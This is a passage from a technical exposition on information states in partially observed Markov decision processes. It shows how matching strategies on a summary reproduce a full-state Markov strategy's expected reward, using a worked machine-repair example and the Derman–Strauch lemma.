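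There is a continuum of possible beliefs, and Hauskrecht accordingly classes the resulting model as an MDP with continuous states. But a finite model with a fixed starting distribution has finitely many histories, so only finitely many beliefs can arise and the sums above are enough. (With continuous signals the sums become integrals, and the functions involved have to be measurable.)

The weighting step assumes that the signal depends only on the present hidden state. Hauskrecht notes that beliefs are not sufficient in models where observations or actions take effect with a lag. Suppose inspection reports arrive a day late. One workshop has an old machine, and another has just replaced its machine with an untested one. In both workshops, the belief that today's machine is good is 0.5, but when yesterday's report arrives, it is evidence only about the first workshop's machine. The recipe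 works again if the hidden state includes yesterday's condition as well as today's.

### Why the strategy cancels

The three steps don't depend on the agent's strategy, which fits the earlier result that the belief after a given history is the same for every strategy that can produce it. In Bayes' rule for a single update, the action probability $g_t(u \mid h)$ multiplies the weight $O(y' \mid s')\, \bar b(s')$ of every hidden state $s'$, so it cancels when the agent normalises. *Introduction* cites a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen for a general discussion of this independence.

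*Belief State as an Information State* (Bacon, 2014) works through this single-update cancellation for deterministic strategies, where $g_t(u \mid h)$ is 1 if the strategy prescribes $u$ and 0 otherwise. When $g_t(u \mid h) = 0$, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 because this agent never takes $u$ after $h$. The three steps still give the belief that another agent would have after taking $u$. The induced kernel is therefore defined for every action, as the transition condition requires.

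The cancellation depends on the agent knowing its own past actions. Kara and Yüksel remark that the belief given the signals alone depends on the strategy, while the belief given the signals and actions does not. For example, suppose the machine's first three signals are "bad", "bad" and "good", and an outsider sees the signals but not the first action. For the outsider, the probability that the machine is bad is 0 if the agent always repairs at the first decision and 0.8 if it never does. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide, the probability is 2/11, or about 0.18, because the "good" signal is evidence of a repair. Someone who also sees the action doesn't need to know the strategy, because the probability is 0 after a repair and 0.8 otherwise.

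It also depends on the agent having seen everything that influenced the action. This generally fails with several decision-makers because each may act on private information, so *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) has to assume the strategy independence of beliefs.

### A summary with no kernel

Now suppose the agent remembers only the last signal, and the machine problem has a fourth signal and a third decision. If the third signal is "bad" and the agent then leaves the machine alone, the probability that the fourth signal is "bad" should be an entry in this summary's kernel.

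Two agents both leave the machine alone at the second decision, whatever they have seen. One always repairs at the first decision, so its machine is good and the fourth signal is "bad" with probability 0.2. The other never repairs. Given only that the third signal was "bad", its machine is bad with probability 0.8, so the fourth signal is "bad" with probability $0.8 \cdot 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot 0.2 = 0.68$. The summary and the action are the same in both cases, so no single kernel can give the correct probability for both agents. For an agent that repairs at the first decision with probability 1/2, the probability is 19/35, or about 0.54.

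The full histories behind the summary show where the disagreement comes from:

| Opening signals and first action, followed by a third signal of "bad" | Probability that the fourth signal is "bad" |
|---|---|
| (bad, bad), left alone | 0.79 |
| (good, bad) or (bad, good), left alone | 0.68 |
| (good, good), left alone | 0.32 |
| any opening signals, repaired | 0.20 |

For an information state, these four numbers would be equal. Here they differ, so their average depends on the weights, and the weights depend on the strategy. The agent that never repairs gives the first three rows weights of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16, so the weighted average is 0.68. The agent that always repairs puts all the weight on the last row.

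Even if the first decision were held fixed, the information state would still have no single transition kernel. Suppose an agent never repairs at the first decision, and at the second does nothing only if both opening signals were "bad". If the third signal is "bad" and this agent does nothing, both opening signals must have been "bad". The summary omits those signals, and the probability rises to 0.79. The expected reward also depends on the strategy. After a third signal of "bad", a repair earns 2.2 on average if the agent never repairs at the first decision and −1 if it always does.

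A summary can be defined without reference to a strategy and still have transition probabilities that depend on the strategy. Tang and colleagues call a rule for compressing information strategy-independent if no strategy appears in its definition, and they give the most recent observation as an example. By that standard "last signal only" is strategy-independent, since $\Psi$ is a fixed function of the history, but its transition probabilities still depend on the strategy.

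A longer memory does not necessarily solve the problem. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives a window of the most recent signals and actions as a simple example of a summary that can fail the two conditions. In the workshop, a repair eventually drops out of such a window, and after that, agents with the same window but different pasts face different odds.

In some models, the last signal is enough. If a new machine arrived before each signal, good or bad with equal probability regardless of the past, older signals would carry no information about the current machine. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for systems with an observed state and an unobserved variable. If the unobserved variable is memoryless, meaning its distribution depends only on the current observed state,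 the transition probabilities between observed states are the same for every strategy that does not use the unobserved variable.

Where no such luck applies, an agent can still act on its last signal, but planning becomes harder. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, study this problem. Given only the current signal $y$, they compute the probability of hidden state $s$ as

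$$\alpha_t(s \mid y) = \frac{O(y \mid s)\, \mu_t(s)}{\sum_{\tilde s} O(y \mid \tilde s)\, \mu_t(\tilde s)},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the distribution of the hidden state at stage $t$ under the strategy so far. For the machine at the second decision, $\mu_2$ makes a bad machine impossible if the agent always repairs and gives it probability 0.5 if it never does, which is why a "bad" signal leads to 0 in one case and 0.8 in the other.

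Changing the strategy at one stage therefore affects what the signals mean at later stages, as well as what actions are worth at earlier ones. The single backward pass that solved the induced model on $D$ is no longer enough. Van Zuijlen and Antunes instead improve the strategy one stage at a time, updating the affected distributions or values before moving to the next. They prove that the expected reward never falls and that the procedure stops at a strategy that no single-stage change can improve, though changing several stages at once might.

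## When does an information-state strategy match a Markov strategy?

The workshop's routine is to repair the machine after (good, bad) but not after (bad, good). Someone who knows only $D$, the number of "bad" signals minus the number of "good" ones, cannot follow this routine, because both histories give $D = 0$. But the two histories are equally likely, so the routine leads to a repair half the time when $D = 0$, and someone who knows only $D$ can repair the machine equally often by tossing a coin. The matching rule extends this idea to every Markov strategy, information state and stage.

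### The rule

Let $g$ be a Markov strategy on the full state and $\rho$ a strategy on the information state $K$. Then $\rho$ matches $g$ if, for every stage $t$ and action $u$,

$$\rho_t(u \mid k) = \mathbb{E}^g\big[\, g_t(u \mid X_t) \,\big|\, K_t = k \,\big] \qquad \text{whenever } \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k) > 0.$$

This is the definition of Tang and colleagues, who call such a $\rho$ "associated with" $g$. To apply it, take all the full states with summary $k$, look up the probability with which $g$ takes action $u$ in each, and average these probabilities. The weight of each full state is its probability given $k$ when the agent follows $g$. As a sum, this is

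$$\rho_t(u \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{x:\ \Psi_t(x) = k} \mathbb{P}^g(X_t = x)\, g_t(u \mid x)}{\sum_{x:\ \Psi_t(x) = k} \mathbb{P}^g(X_t = x)}.$$

Each term in the numerator is the probability that the agent is in full state $x$ and takes $u$. The whole numerator is therefore the probability that the summary is $k$ and the agent takes $u$, and the denominator is the probability that the summary is $k$. So

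$$\rho_t(u \mid k) = \mathbb{P}^g(U_t = u \mid K_t = k).$$

In other words, $\rho$ takes each action with the probability that an observer would assign to it if they knew the agent was following $g$ and saw $K_t$ but not $X_t$.

Suppose $g$ repairs the machine with probability 0.9 after (bad, good) and 0.3 after (good, bad). Each history has probability 0.16, so the matching strategy at $D = 0$ is

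$$\rho_1(\text{repair} \mid 0) = \frac{0.16 \cdot 0.9 + 0.16 \cdot 0.3}{0.16 + 0.16} = \frac{0.192}{0.32} = 0.6.$$

Under both strategies, 19.2% of all runs have mixed signals followed by a repair. $D = 2$ and $D = -2$ each have only one history to average over, so $\rho$ equals $g$ there.

The formula makes sense for any summary, including the last signal alone. The next section proves that $\rho$ and $g$ earn the same expected reward, a result that requires the summary to be an information state.

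### What the matching strategy depends on

The average is weighted, and the weights in the example were equal only because the two histories were equally likely. Suppose the inspectors' habits made (bad, good) three times as likely as (good, bad), with probabilities 0.24 and 0.08, without changing the belief after any of the four histories. Then

$$\rho_1(\text{repair} \mid 0) = \frac{0.24 \cdot 0.9 + 0.08 \cdot 0.3}{0.32} = 0.75.$$

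The strategy $g$ is the same as before. $P$ and $r$ are also the same, because they depend on the opening signals only through the belief. The matching strategy changes because the initial distribution $\nu$ has changed.

At later stages the weights also depend on what $g$ did earlier. Go back to the original probabilities, and suppose $g$ always repairs after (bad, bad). At the second decision, $K_2 = 1$ means that two of the three signals were "bad" and the agent has not repaired the machine. Under this $g$, that can happen in two ways:

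- (bad, good), no repair, then "bad", with probability $0.16 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.5 = 0.008$;
- (good, bad), no repair, then "bad", with probability $0.16 \cdot 0.7 \cdot 0.5 = 0.056$.

The weights are therefore 1/8 and 7/8. If $g$ repairs in the first case and not in the second, $\rho_2(\text{repair} \mid 1) = 1/8$. If $g$ had swapped 0.3 and 0.9 at the first decision, the weights would be 7/8 and 1/8, and $\rho_2(\text{repair} \mid 1)$ would be 7/8, even though $g$ acts the same way at the second decision.

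The factor 0.5 in these products is the probability of the third signal, which comes from $P$. It cancels because it is the same for both histories. If $g$ sometimes waited after (bad, bad), that history could also lead to $K_2 = 1$, with a factor of 4/17, and the dynamics would affect $\rho$ too.

In general, the probabilities of the full states follow from $\nu$ by a forward pass:

$$\mathbb{P}^g(X_{t+1} = x') = \sum_{x, u} \mathbb{P}^g(X_t = x)\, g_t(u \mid x)\, P_t(x' \mid x, u).$$

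The sum runs over all full states, so calculating $\rho$ exactly can require going through all the histories that the summary was meant to replace. Once $\rho$ is known, following it requires only $K$. Someone who can run $g$ many times can also estimate $\rho$ by counting how often each action follows each value of $K$, without calculating anything from the model.

So the same summary $\Psi$ works for every strategy, but $\rho$ depends on the strategy being matched. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves a version of the result for systems that change at random moments and notes that the matching strategy depends on both the initial distribution and the original strategy.

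The matching strategy $\rho$ may also need the stage number when $g$ does not. In the earlier clock example, the clock gains or loses a minute each day, and the information state is the size of its error. If the clock starts out right and $g$ resets it only when it is exactly three minutes fast, then after three days an error of three minutes is equally likely to be fast or slow, so $\rho$ resets the clock with probability 1/2. After five days, without resets, five equally likely sequences of gains and losses would leave the clock three minutes slow and five would leave it three minutes fast. But in two of the five fast sequences, the clock was already three minutes fast on day three, and $g$ reset it then. That leaves three fast sequences and five slow ones, so $\rho$ resets the clock with probability 3/8.

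The rule does not constrain $\rho$ at values of $K$ that $g$ never reaches. For example, if $g$ never repairs at the first decision, the value "repaired" has probability zero at the second, so the average would be 0/0 and any choice of $\rho$ is allowed there. One $g$ can therefore have many matching strategies, which differ only at such values. What $g$ would do in a full state it never reaches has no effect on $\rho$, because that state has weight zero.

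### Which details the average loses

The workshop's routine is deterministic, but its matching strategy repairs with probability 1/2 at $D = 0$. An average of probabilities equals 1 only if every probability with positive weight equals 1. So $\rho$ is deterministic at $k$ exactly when $g$ always takes the same action in all the full states it reaches with summary $k$. Similarly, if $g$ never takes an action at $k$, neither does $\rho$.

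Many strategies $g$ share the same $\rho$, so $\rho$ does not determine $g$. Any two repair probabilities after the mixed signals that add up to 1.2, such as 0.9 and 0.3, 1 and 0.2, or 0.6 and 0.6, give $\rho_1(\text{repair} \mid 0) = 0.6$. If these strategies also agree after (bad, bad) and (good, good), and use only $K_2$ at the second decision, then they have the same matching strategy at both stages.

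In the other direction, every information-state strategy is also a Markov strategy on the full state. An agent in full state $x$ can compute $\Psi_t(x)$ and act on that alone:

$$\hat g_t(u \mid x) = \rho_t(u \mid \Psi_t(x)).$$

This lifted strategy treats all full states with the same summary alike, so averaging over them gives the same number whatever the weights. Therefore $\rho$ matches its own lift, $\hat g$. For example, averaging the strategy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 and then lifting the result gives 0.6 after both orders, and repeating both steps changes nothing.

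Lifting also gives meaning to expressions such as $\mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k)$ and $J(\rho)$, which refer to the original problem, with its full states and kernel $P$, when the agent follows $\hat g$.

### Discarded information as a coin toss

An agent that knows one opening signal was "bad" and the other was "good" learns nothing more about the machine from their order. MIT lecture notes on sufficiency describe the same situation for repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown probability of heads. Given the total number of heads, all orders are equally likely, whatever that probability is.

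In the machine example, the order therefore works like the result of a fair coin flip. Under $g$, the agent repairs with probability 0.9 on one result and 0.3 on the other, which makes 0.6 overall. Under the matching strategy, the agent ignores that result and makes a fresh draw, repairing with probability 0.6. Tang and colleagues give this intuition for their result on games, where they treat the information that a player discards as a "private randomization device".

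An information state can discard information that isn't pure noise. In the clock example, it has to predict only the costs and the future sizes of the error, and the sign of the error behaves like a coin toss only with respect to those quantities.

An agent that remembers its old coin can also use it more than once, whereas $\rho$ draws afresh at every stage. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before the first signals arrive and then follows one of two deterministic strategies on $K$:

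- After heads, it repairs if $D = 2$, waits if $D = 0$, and repairs if $K_2 = 1$.
- After tails, it waits if $D = 2$, repairs if $D = 0$, and waits if $K_2 = 1$.

Both strategies wait at $D = -2$, which cannot lead to $K_2 = 1$. When this agent reaches $K_2 = 1$, it always repairs if $D$ was 0 and never does if $D$ was 2. A strategy that uses only $K_2$ cannot distinguish these cases, so it can only repair with the overall probability. This is 2/3 because the route through $D = 0$ is twice as likely as the route through $D = 2$ ($0.5 \cdot 0.32 \cdot 0.5 = 0.08$ against $0.5 \cdot 0.34 \cdot \tfrac{4}{17} = 0.04$).

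Kuhn's 1953 theorem shows that, for an agent that remembers its full history, randomizing once at the start is equivalent to randomizing afresh at each stage. Tang and colleagues note that this equivalence fails for strategies on $K$, because an agent may be unable to recover $K_{t-1}$ from $K_t$. They therefore work directly with strategies that randomize at each stage.

### The comparison with Rao–Blackwell

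Tang and colleagues also relate the construction to the Rao–Blackwell estimator in statistics, which replaces an estimator of an unknown parameter with its expected value given a sufficient statistic. The new estimator depends on the data only through that statistic, and its mean squared error is never larger than the original's.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $\theta$. A statistician tosses it twice and estimates $\theta$ as 1 if the first toss was heads and 0 otherwise. If exactly one toss was heads, it is equally likely to have been the first or the second, so the Rao–Blackwell estimate is 1/2. The Rao–Blackwell estimate reduces the mean squared error from $\theta(1-\theta)$ to $\theta(1-\theta)/2$.

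Rao–Blackwell and the matching rule both average over what the summary leaves out, but Rao–Blackwell averages the estimates, while the matching rule averages the probabilities of actions. Applied to the coin, the matching rule would have the statistician guess 1 or 0 with probability 1/2 each after exactly one head. The overall probability of guessing 1 is then $\theta^2 + \theta(1-\theta) = \theta$, the same as before, so the error is also unchanged. Rao–Blackwell reduces the error by estimating 1/2 after one head, which has a smaller expected squared error than choosing randomly between 0 and 1. The workshop has no such intermediate action, because it cannot repair half a machine, so the matching strategy performs exactly as well as $g$.

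A closer statistical counterpart is a theorem in *On Statistical Decision Problems with Nuisance Parameters* (Okuma, 1975). It takes a rule that may choose its action at random and averages the rule's distributions over actions given a sufficient statistic. The averaged rule has exactly the same expected loss as the original for every value of the parameter. *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions* (Bahadur, 1954) had already extended the case for relying on sufficient statistics to sequential experiments, where the data arrive in stages. *A Characterization of Sufficiency* (Bahadur, 1955) proved a converse. Under certain structural conditions, a statistic must be sufficient if, for every rule, some rule based on the statistic alone does at least as well.

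The weights depend on different things in the two settings. The conditional distribution of the data given a sufficient statistic does not depend on $\theta$, so a statistician can compute the average without knowing $\theta$. In Okuma's problem, the choice of rule also does not affect the data. An agent's strategy, however, affects which full states arise, so the weights in $\rho$ depend on $g$ and must be computed stage by stage.

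### Earlier versions in control theory

A special case of this rule appeared in control theory almost sixty years before Tang and colleagues stated it in general. In *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, Derman and Strauch (1966) considered a finite system whose state the agent sees. The full state in their problem is the record of all states and decisions so far, and the summary is the current state. From any rule that uses the record, they built a rule that takes each decision with the conditional probability it had under the original rule, given the current state and the starting state. They proved that the state and decision at each time have the same joint probabilities under both rules. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls this the Derman–Strauch Lemma.

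Derman and Strauch were interested in problems with constraints on long-run averages, where the best rule may have to use the past. Earlier examples had shown that rules using only the current state, and not the time, cannot always reproduce the averages that a rule using the past achieves. Their construction reproduces these averages because its probabilities may change from one stage to the next.

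A related rule conditions on more than the current summary. Feinberg (2005), in *On State Space Reduction in Sequential Decision Processes*, splits the state into a part to keep and a part to drop, and assumes that the dropped part does not affect the transition probabilities of the kept part. The new strategy then takes each action with its conditional probability given all the kept parts and actions so far:

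$$\sigma_t(u \mid k_1, u_1, \dots, k_t) = \mathbb{P}^g(U_t = u \mid k_1, u_1, \dots, k_t).$$

Feinberg applies this to a queue whose controller switches a server on and off and sees how much work each arriving customer brings. The costs depend only on the total workload and the server's condition, so any strategy that uses the details of the arrivals has the same long-run average cost as some strategy that ignores them.

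Because $\sigma$ can use earlier summaries, it can act differently in cases where $\rho$ must act the same. For the agent that tossed a coin before the first signals, when $K_2 = 1$, $\sigma$ always repairs if $D$ was 0 and never repairs if $D$ was 2, while $\rho$ repairs with probability 2/3 in both cases.

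## Why do matching strategies earn the same expected reward?

At each value of the information state $K$, a matching strategy $\rho$ takes each action as often as the original strategy $g$ does, but not necessarily in the same full states. If $g$ repairs the machine with probability 0.9 after (bad, good) and 0.3 after (good, bad), most of its repairs after mixed signals follow (bad, good). The matching strategy repairs with the same probability after either order. According to the Policy Equivalence Lemma of Tang and colleagues, this difference does not affect the expected total reward.

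**Lemma.** Let $K$ be an information state for $(P, r)$, let $g$ be a Markov strategy on the full state, and let $\rho$ be an information-state strategy that matches $g$. Then

1. $\mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k)$ for every stage $t$ and every value $k$;
2. $J(g) = J(\rho)$.

As before, both sides of each equation refer to the original problem, with its full states and kernel $P$.

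### The proof

Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, explains the idea for a system whose state the agent sees. If two strategies give the same probability distribution over states at some stage, and take each action with the same probability in each state, then they also give the same distribution over states at the next stage. The proof of the lemma applies this reasoning to $K$.

We start part 1 with the first stage. The value of $K_1$ depends only on $X_1$, which has distribution $\nu$ whatever the agent does later. So $K_1$ has distribution $\nu^K$ under both strategies.

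Now suppose that $K_t$ has the same distribution under both strategies. To find the distribution of $K_{t+1}$ under $g$, split the event $K_{t+1} = k'$ according to the summary and action that came before it:

$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_{t+1} = k') = \sum_{k,\,u} \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k)\; \mathbb{P}^g(U_t = u \mid K_t = k)\; \mathbb{P}^g(K_{t+1} = k' \mid K_t = k, U_t = u).$$

This holds for any summary and any strategy. Each of the three factors has a replacement:

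- $\mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k)$ equals $\mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k)$, by the supposition about stage $t$.
- $\mathbb{P}^g(U_t = u \mid K_t = k)$ equals $\rho_t(u \mid k)$, by the matching rule.
- $\mathbb{P}^g(K_{t+1} = k' \mid K_t = k, U_t = u)$ equals $P^K_t(k' \mid k, u)$, because the transition condition makes $K$ follow the induced kernel under every strategy.

Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_{t+1} = k') = \sum_{k,\,u} \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k)\, \rho_t(u \mid k)\, P^K_t(k' \mid k, u) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_{t+1} = k').$$

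The last equality holds because $K$ follows the same induced kernel when the agent uses $\rho$. By induction, part 1 is true at every stage.

The matching rule does not specify how $\rho$ acts at a value $k$ of $K$ that $g$ reaches with probability zero at stage $t$. The proof still holds because $\rho$ also reaches $k$ with probability zero at that stage, so the terms for $k$ are zero in both sums.

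For part 2, multiply the probability of each summary by the probability of each action given that summary:

$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u) = \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k)\, \rho_t(u \mid k) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k)\, \rho_t(u \mid k) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k, U_t = u).$$

So the summary and the action have the same joint distribution at each stage. By the reward condition, $r_t(X_t, U_t) = r^K_t(K_t, U_t)$, and so

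$$\mathbb{E}^g[r_t(X_t, U_t)] = \sum_{k,\,u} r^K_t(k, u)\, \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u) = \sum_{k,\,u} r^K_t(k, u)\, \mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k, U_t = u) = \mathbb{E}^\rho[r_t(X_t, U_t)].$$

The expected total reward is the sum of the expected rewards at each stage, even if the rewards at different stages depend on one another. Since $g$ and $\rho$ earn the same expected reward at each stage, $J(g) = J(\rho)$.

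Only the last step uses the reward condition. If a customer paid a bonus of 1 for each repair after (bad, good), $K$ would still have the same distribution under $g$ and $\rho$, but the bonus would add $0.16 \cdot 0.9 = 0.144$ to the expected reward of $g$ and $0.16 \cdot 0.6 = 0.096$ to that of $\rho$.

### Finishing the machine example

Let $g$ repair with probability 0.9 after (bad, good) and 0.3 after (good, bad), as before. Suppose that at the first decision it always repairs after two "bad" signals and never after two "good" ones. At the second decision, it repairs only when $K_2 = 1$, in which case the machine is bad with probability 0.8. The matching strategy $\rho$ does the same, except that it repairs with probability 0.6 after mixed signals in either order.

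The second decision can then begin in four ways:

| $K_2$ | Probability that the machine is bad | How often this happens under $g$ | How often this happens under $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "repaired" | 0 | 0.34 + 0.16 · 0.9 + 0.16 · 0.3 = 0.532 | 0.34 + 0.32 · 0.6 = 0.532 |
| −3 | 1/65 | 0.34 · 13/17 = 0.26 | 0.34 · 13/17 = 0.26 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.34 · 4/17 + 0.16 · 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.16 · 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.144 | 0.34 · 4/17 + 0.32 · 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.144 |
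| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 · 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.16 · 0.7 · 0.5 = 0.064 | 0.32 · 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.064 |

The value $K_2 = 3$ does not occur, because both strategies repair the machine after two "bad" signals.

At the first decision, a repair earns 47/17 on average after two "bad" signals and 1 after mixed signals. Under both strategies, the probability of seeing two "bad" signals and repairing is 0.34, and the probability of seeing mixed signals and repairing is 0.192, so both earn $0.34 \cdot \tfrac{47}{17} + 0.192 \cdot 1 = 1.132$. At the second decision, both strategies repair at $K_2 = 1$ with total probability 0.064 and earn 2.2 on average when they do, which adds $0.064 \cdot 2.2 = 0.1408$. The expected total is 1.2728 under both strategies.

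The totals also agree if $g$ uses the order of the signals again at the second decision. Suppose $g$ now repairs at $K_2 = 1$ only if the opening signals were (bad, good). It does so with probability 0.008, so the second decision earns $0.008 \cdot 2.2 = 0.0176$. The matching strategy repairs at $K_2 = 1$ with probability 1/8, as calculated earlier, and earns $0.064 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 2.2 = 0.0176$. Both totals fall to 1.1496.

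### The classical result about optimal values

The best possible total for the machine is 1.292, and $g$ earns 1.2728. The difference of 0.0192 arises because $g$ repairs immediately after mixed signals in 19.2% of runs, which earns 0.1 less than waiting for the third signal. The matching strategy also repairs too early in 19.2% of runs.

The classical result about information states does not cover such strategies, because it compares only the best that an agent can do. Let $V_t(x)$ be the highest expected reward that an agent can earn from stage $t$ onwards, starting in full state $x$. Let $V^K_t(k)$ be the corresponding number for the induced model on $K$. The result is that

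$$V_t(x) = V^K_t(\Psi_t(x)) \qquad \text{for every full state } x.$$

Tang and colleagues cite this as standard, and Subramanian and colleagues prove it by working backwards. After the last stage there is nothing left to earn, so both sides are zero. Suppose the equation holds at stage $t+1$, and write $k = \Psi_t(x)$. Then for every action $u$,

$$r_t(x, u) + \sum_{x'} P_t(x' \mid x, u)\, V_{t+1}(x') = r^K_t(k, u) + \sum_{k'} P^K_t(k' \mid k, u)\, V^K_{t+1}(k').$$

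The rewards agree by the reward condition. The sums agree because $V_{t+1}$ depends only on the next summary, which has the same probabilities in both models by the transition condition. So each action has the same value in both models, and so does the best action.

This justifies the backward calculation used to solve the machine's induced model. Subramanian and colleagues also show that an information-state strategy is optimal from every history if and only if, at each value of $K$, it uses only the actions worth most in this calculation. Unlike the matching rule, the calculation doesn't need an initial distribution or a strategy to imitate.

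The equivalence lemma gives another way to show that an agent loses no expected reward by using only $K$. If a strategy $g$ on the full state earns the highest possible expected total, its matching strategy earns the same total. No information-state strategy can earn more, because an agent that sees the full state could follow it too. So the best expected total is the same for both classes, and matching turns every optimal strategy on the full state into an optimal one on $K$.

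The classical equation holds at every full state, while the lemma equates only expected total rewards from the start. After (bad, good), $g$ earns $0.9 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 1.1 = 1.01$ on average over the two decisions, and after (good, bad) it earns 1.07. The matching strategy earns 1.04 after either order. Since the two orders are equally likely, $g$ also earns 1.04 on average across them.

When $g$ is optimal, averaging preserves the expected reward for a simpler reason. Two full states with the same summary have the same best actions, so if $g$ reaches both and treats them differently, it must be choosing among actions that are tied for best. Any mixture of those actions is equally good. A strategy that is not optimal can take a bad action more often in one full state than in the other, so its matching strategy has to weight the full states correctly to take that action as often as the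 original strategy does.

The classical result implies that *some* information-state strategy earns as much as $g$. Applying it to $r$ and then to $-r$ shows that the highest and lowest expected totals are the same for strategies on $K$ as for strategies on the full state. The expected total for $g$, $J(g)$, lies between them. If we start with the worst information-state strategy and gradually change its action probabilities into those of the best one, the expected total changes continuously, so it equals $J(g)$ at some point.

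But a strategy found in this way depends on $r$, and the information state may have a different distribution under it than under $g$. The formula for the matching strategy $\rho$ does not contain $r$, so the same $\rho$ earns the same expected reward as $g$ for every reward function that satisfies the reward condition. This is useful when an agent cares about more than one total reward.

### Limits on a second total

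Suppose the workshop can make at most 0.42 repairs per machine on average over the two decisions. The optimal strategies make 0.5, so they exceed this limit.

The workshop could instead always wait at the first decision. At the second, it could repair the machine after three "bad" signals, and also after two "bad" signals and one "good" one unless the "good" signal came last. Three "bad" signals have probability 0.26, and each order of two "bad" and one "good" has probability 0.08. The strategy therefore makes $0.26 + 0.16 = 0.42$ repairs on average and earns

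$$0.26 \cdot \tfrac{191}{65} + 0.16 \cdot 2.2 = 1.116.$$

To show that no strategy within the limit earns more, we subtract 2.2 from the reward for every repair. A repair at $K_2 = 1$ then gains nothing, while one at $K_2 = 3$ still gains $\tfrac{191}{65} - 2.2 = \tfrac{48}{65}$. Repairing immediately after two "bad" signals gains no more on average than waiting for the third, and all other repairs reduce the total. The best total after the subtraction is therefore $0.26 \cdot \tfrac{48}{65} = 0.192$. Without the subtraction, a strategy that makes at most 0.42 repairs on average can earn at most $0.192 + 0.42 \cdot 2.2 = 1.116$.

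This strategy uses the order of the signals. Its matching strategy also waits at the first decision and repairs when $K_2 = 3$, but when $K_2 = 1$ it repairs with probability 2/3. The number of repairs is the total reward under a function that gives 1 for each repair and 0 otherwise, and this function satisfies the reward condition. By the lemma, the matching strategy also makes 0.42 repairs on average and earns 1.116, so it is optimal within the limit.

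Here randomization is necessary. The best deterministic strategy on $K$ within the limit repairs the machine only after two "bad" opening signals, and it earns 0.94. Maximizing $r$ alone would not find the better strategy, because that strategy is not optimal when repairs are unlimited.

### Derman and Strauch's theorem

The theorem that Derman and Strauch proved in 1966 is the special case in which the agent sees the system's state $S_t$ and the summary keeps only its current value:

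$$X_t = (S_1, U_1, S_2, \dots, U_{t-1}, S_t), \qquad K_t = S_t.$$

If the reward depends only on the current state and action, then $K$ satisfies the reward condition. It also satisfies the transition condition, with induced kernel $M$, because $S_{t+1}$ has distribution $M(\,\cdot \mid S_t, U_t)$ whatever happened earlier.

For any strategy $g$ that uses the whole past, the matching strategy $\rho$ uses only the current state and the stage number. The proof above then gives $\mathbb{P}^g(S_t = s, U_t = u) = \mathbb{P}^\rho(S_t = s, U_t = u)$ at every stage, which is Derman and Strauch's theorem. Their rule also conditions on the starting state, so it may differ between starting states. Their induction computes each stage's joint distribution of state and action from the previous one. Multiplying the previous joint distribution by the transition probabilities and summing gives the next state's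 distribution, and multiplying that by their rule's action probabilities gives the next joint distribution.

For example, an agent maintains a machine whose condition it can see. The machine starts out good, and a good machine becomes bad with probability 1/3 before the next stage. A bad machine stays bad unless the agent repairs it, and a repaired machine is good at the next stage. The agent repairs the machine only if it is bad now and was also bad at the previous stage, so the agent has to remember the machine's previous condition.

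At stage 2, the machine is bad with probability 1/3, and the agent waits. At stage 3, it has been bad for two stages with probability 1/3 and is newly bad with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{9}$. The agent repairs it only if it has been bad for two stages. The matching strategy depends only on the stage and whether the machine is currently bad. At stage 3 the machine is bad with probability 5/9, so the matching strategy repairs a bad machine with probability $\tfrac{1}{3} \big/ \tfrac{5}{9} = \tfrac{3}{5}$.

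Under both strategies, the agent repairs the machine at stage 3 with probability 1/3 and leaves it bad with probability 2/9. The machine is good at stage 3 with probability 4/9 and then fails with probability 1/3, so at stage 4 it is bad with probability $\tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{4}{9} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{10}{27}$ under both.

In this example, the matching strategy is randomized even though the original rule is deterministic. Derman and Strauch note that Blackwell and Maitra had studied deterministic rules that use only the state and the time, and extend this class to include randomized rules. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites the modern form of the theorem, a corollary in Puterman's textbook, and also notes that the Markov strategy may have to randomize.

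As with information states, one result concerns only optimal values. *Markov Strategies in Dynamic Programming* shows that, for countably many states and under a condition on the positive rewards, the least upper bound on expected total reward is the same for Markov strategies as for all strategies. This result does not identify which Markov strategy reproduces a given strategy's behaviour, which is needed in problems with limits on several totals. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* considers an agent that minimizes one expected total cost while keeping others below fixed limits. It uses Derman and Strauch's theorem to restrict the search to Markov strategies, since each expected total depends only on the joint distribution of state and action at each stage.

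The equivalence lemma also follows from Derman and Strauch's theorem. Since the information state follows $P^K$ under every strategy, the summaries and actions alone form a fully observed system, controlled by a strategy that may depend on all the summaries and actions so far. Feinberg constructs this strategy. Applying Derman and Strauch's theorem to it gives $\rho$, which uses only the current summary.

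Díaz-Infante Velasco and colleagues consider strategies that use the whole record of information states. Each information state consists of the latest observation and the belief, so the record contains every observation the agent has made. They prove that for any strategy on the original history, some strategy on this record gives the observations, beliefs and actions the same joint distribution over time, and has the same expected total cost over any finite horizon. No averaging is needed because the agent has not forgotten anything.

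## Which outcomes coincide and which do not?

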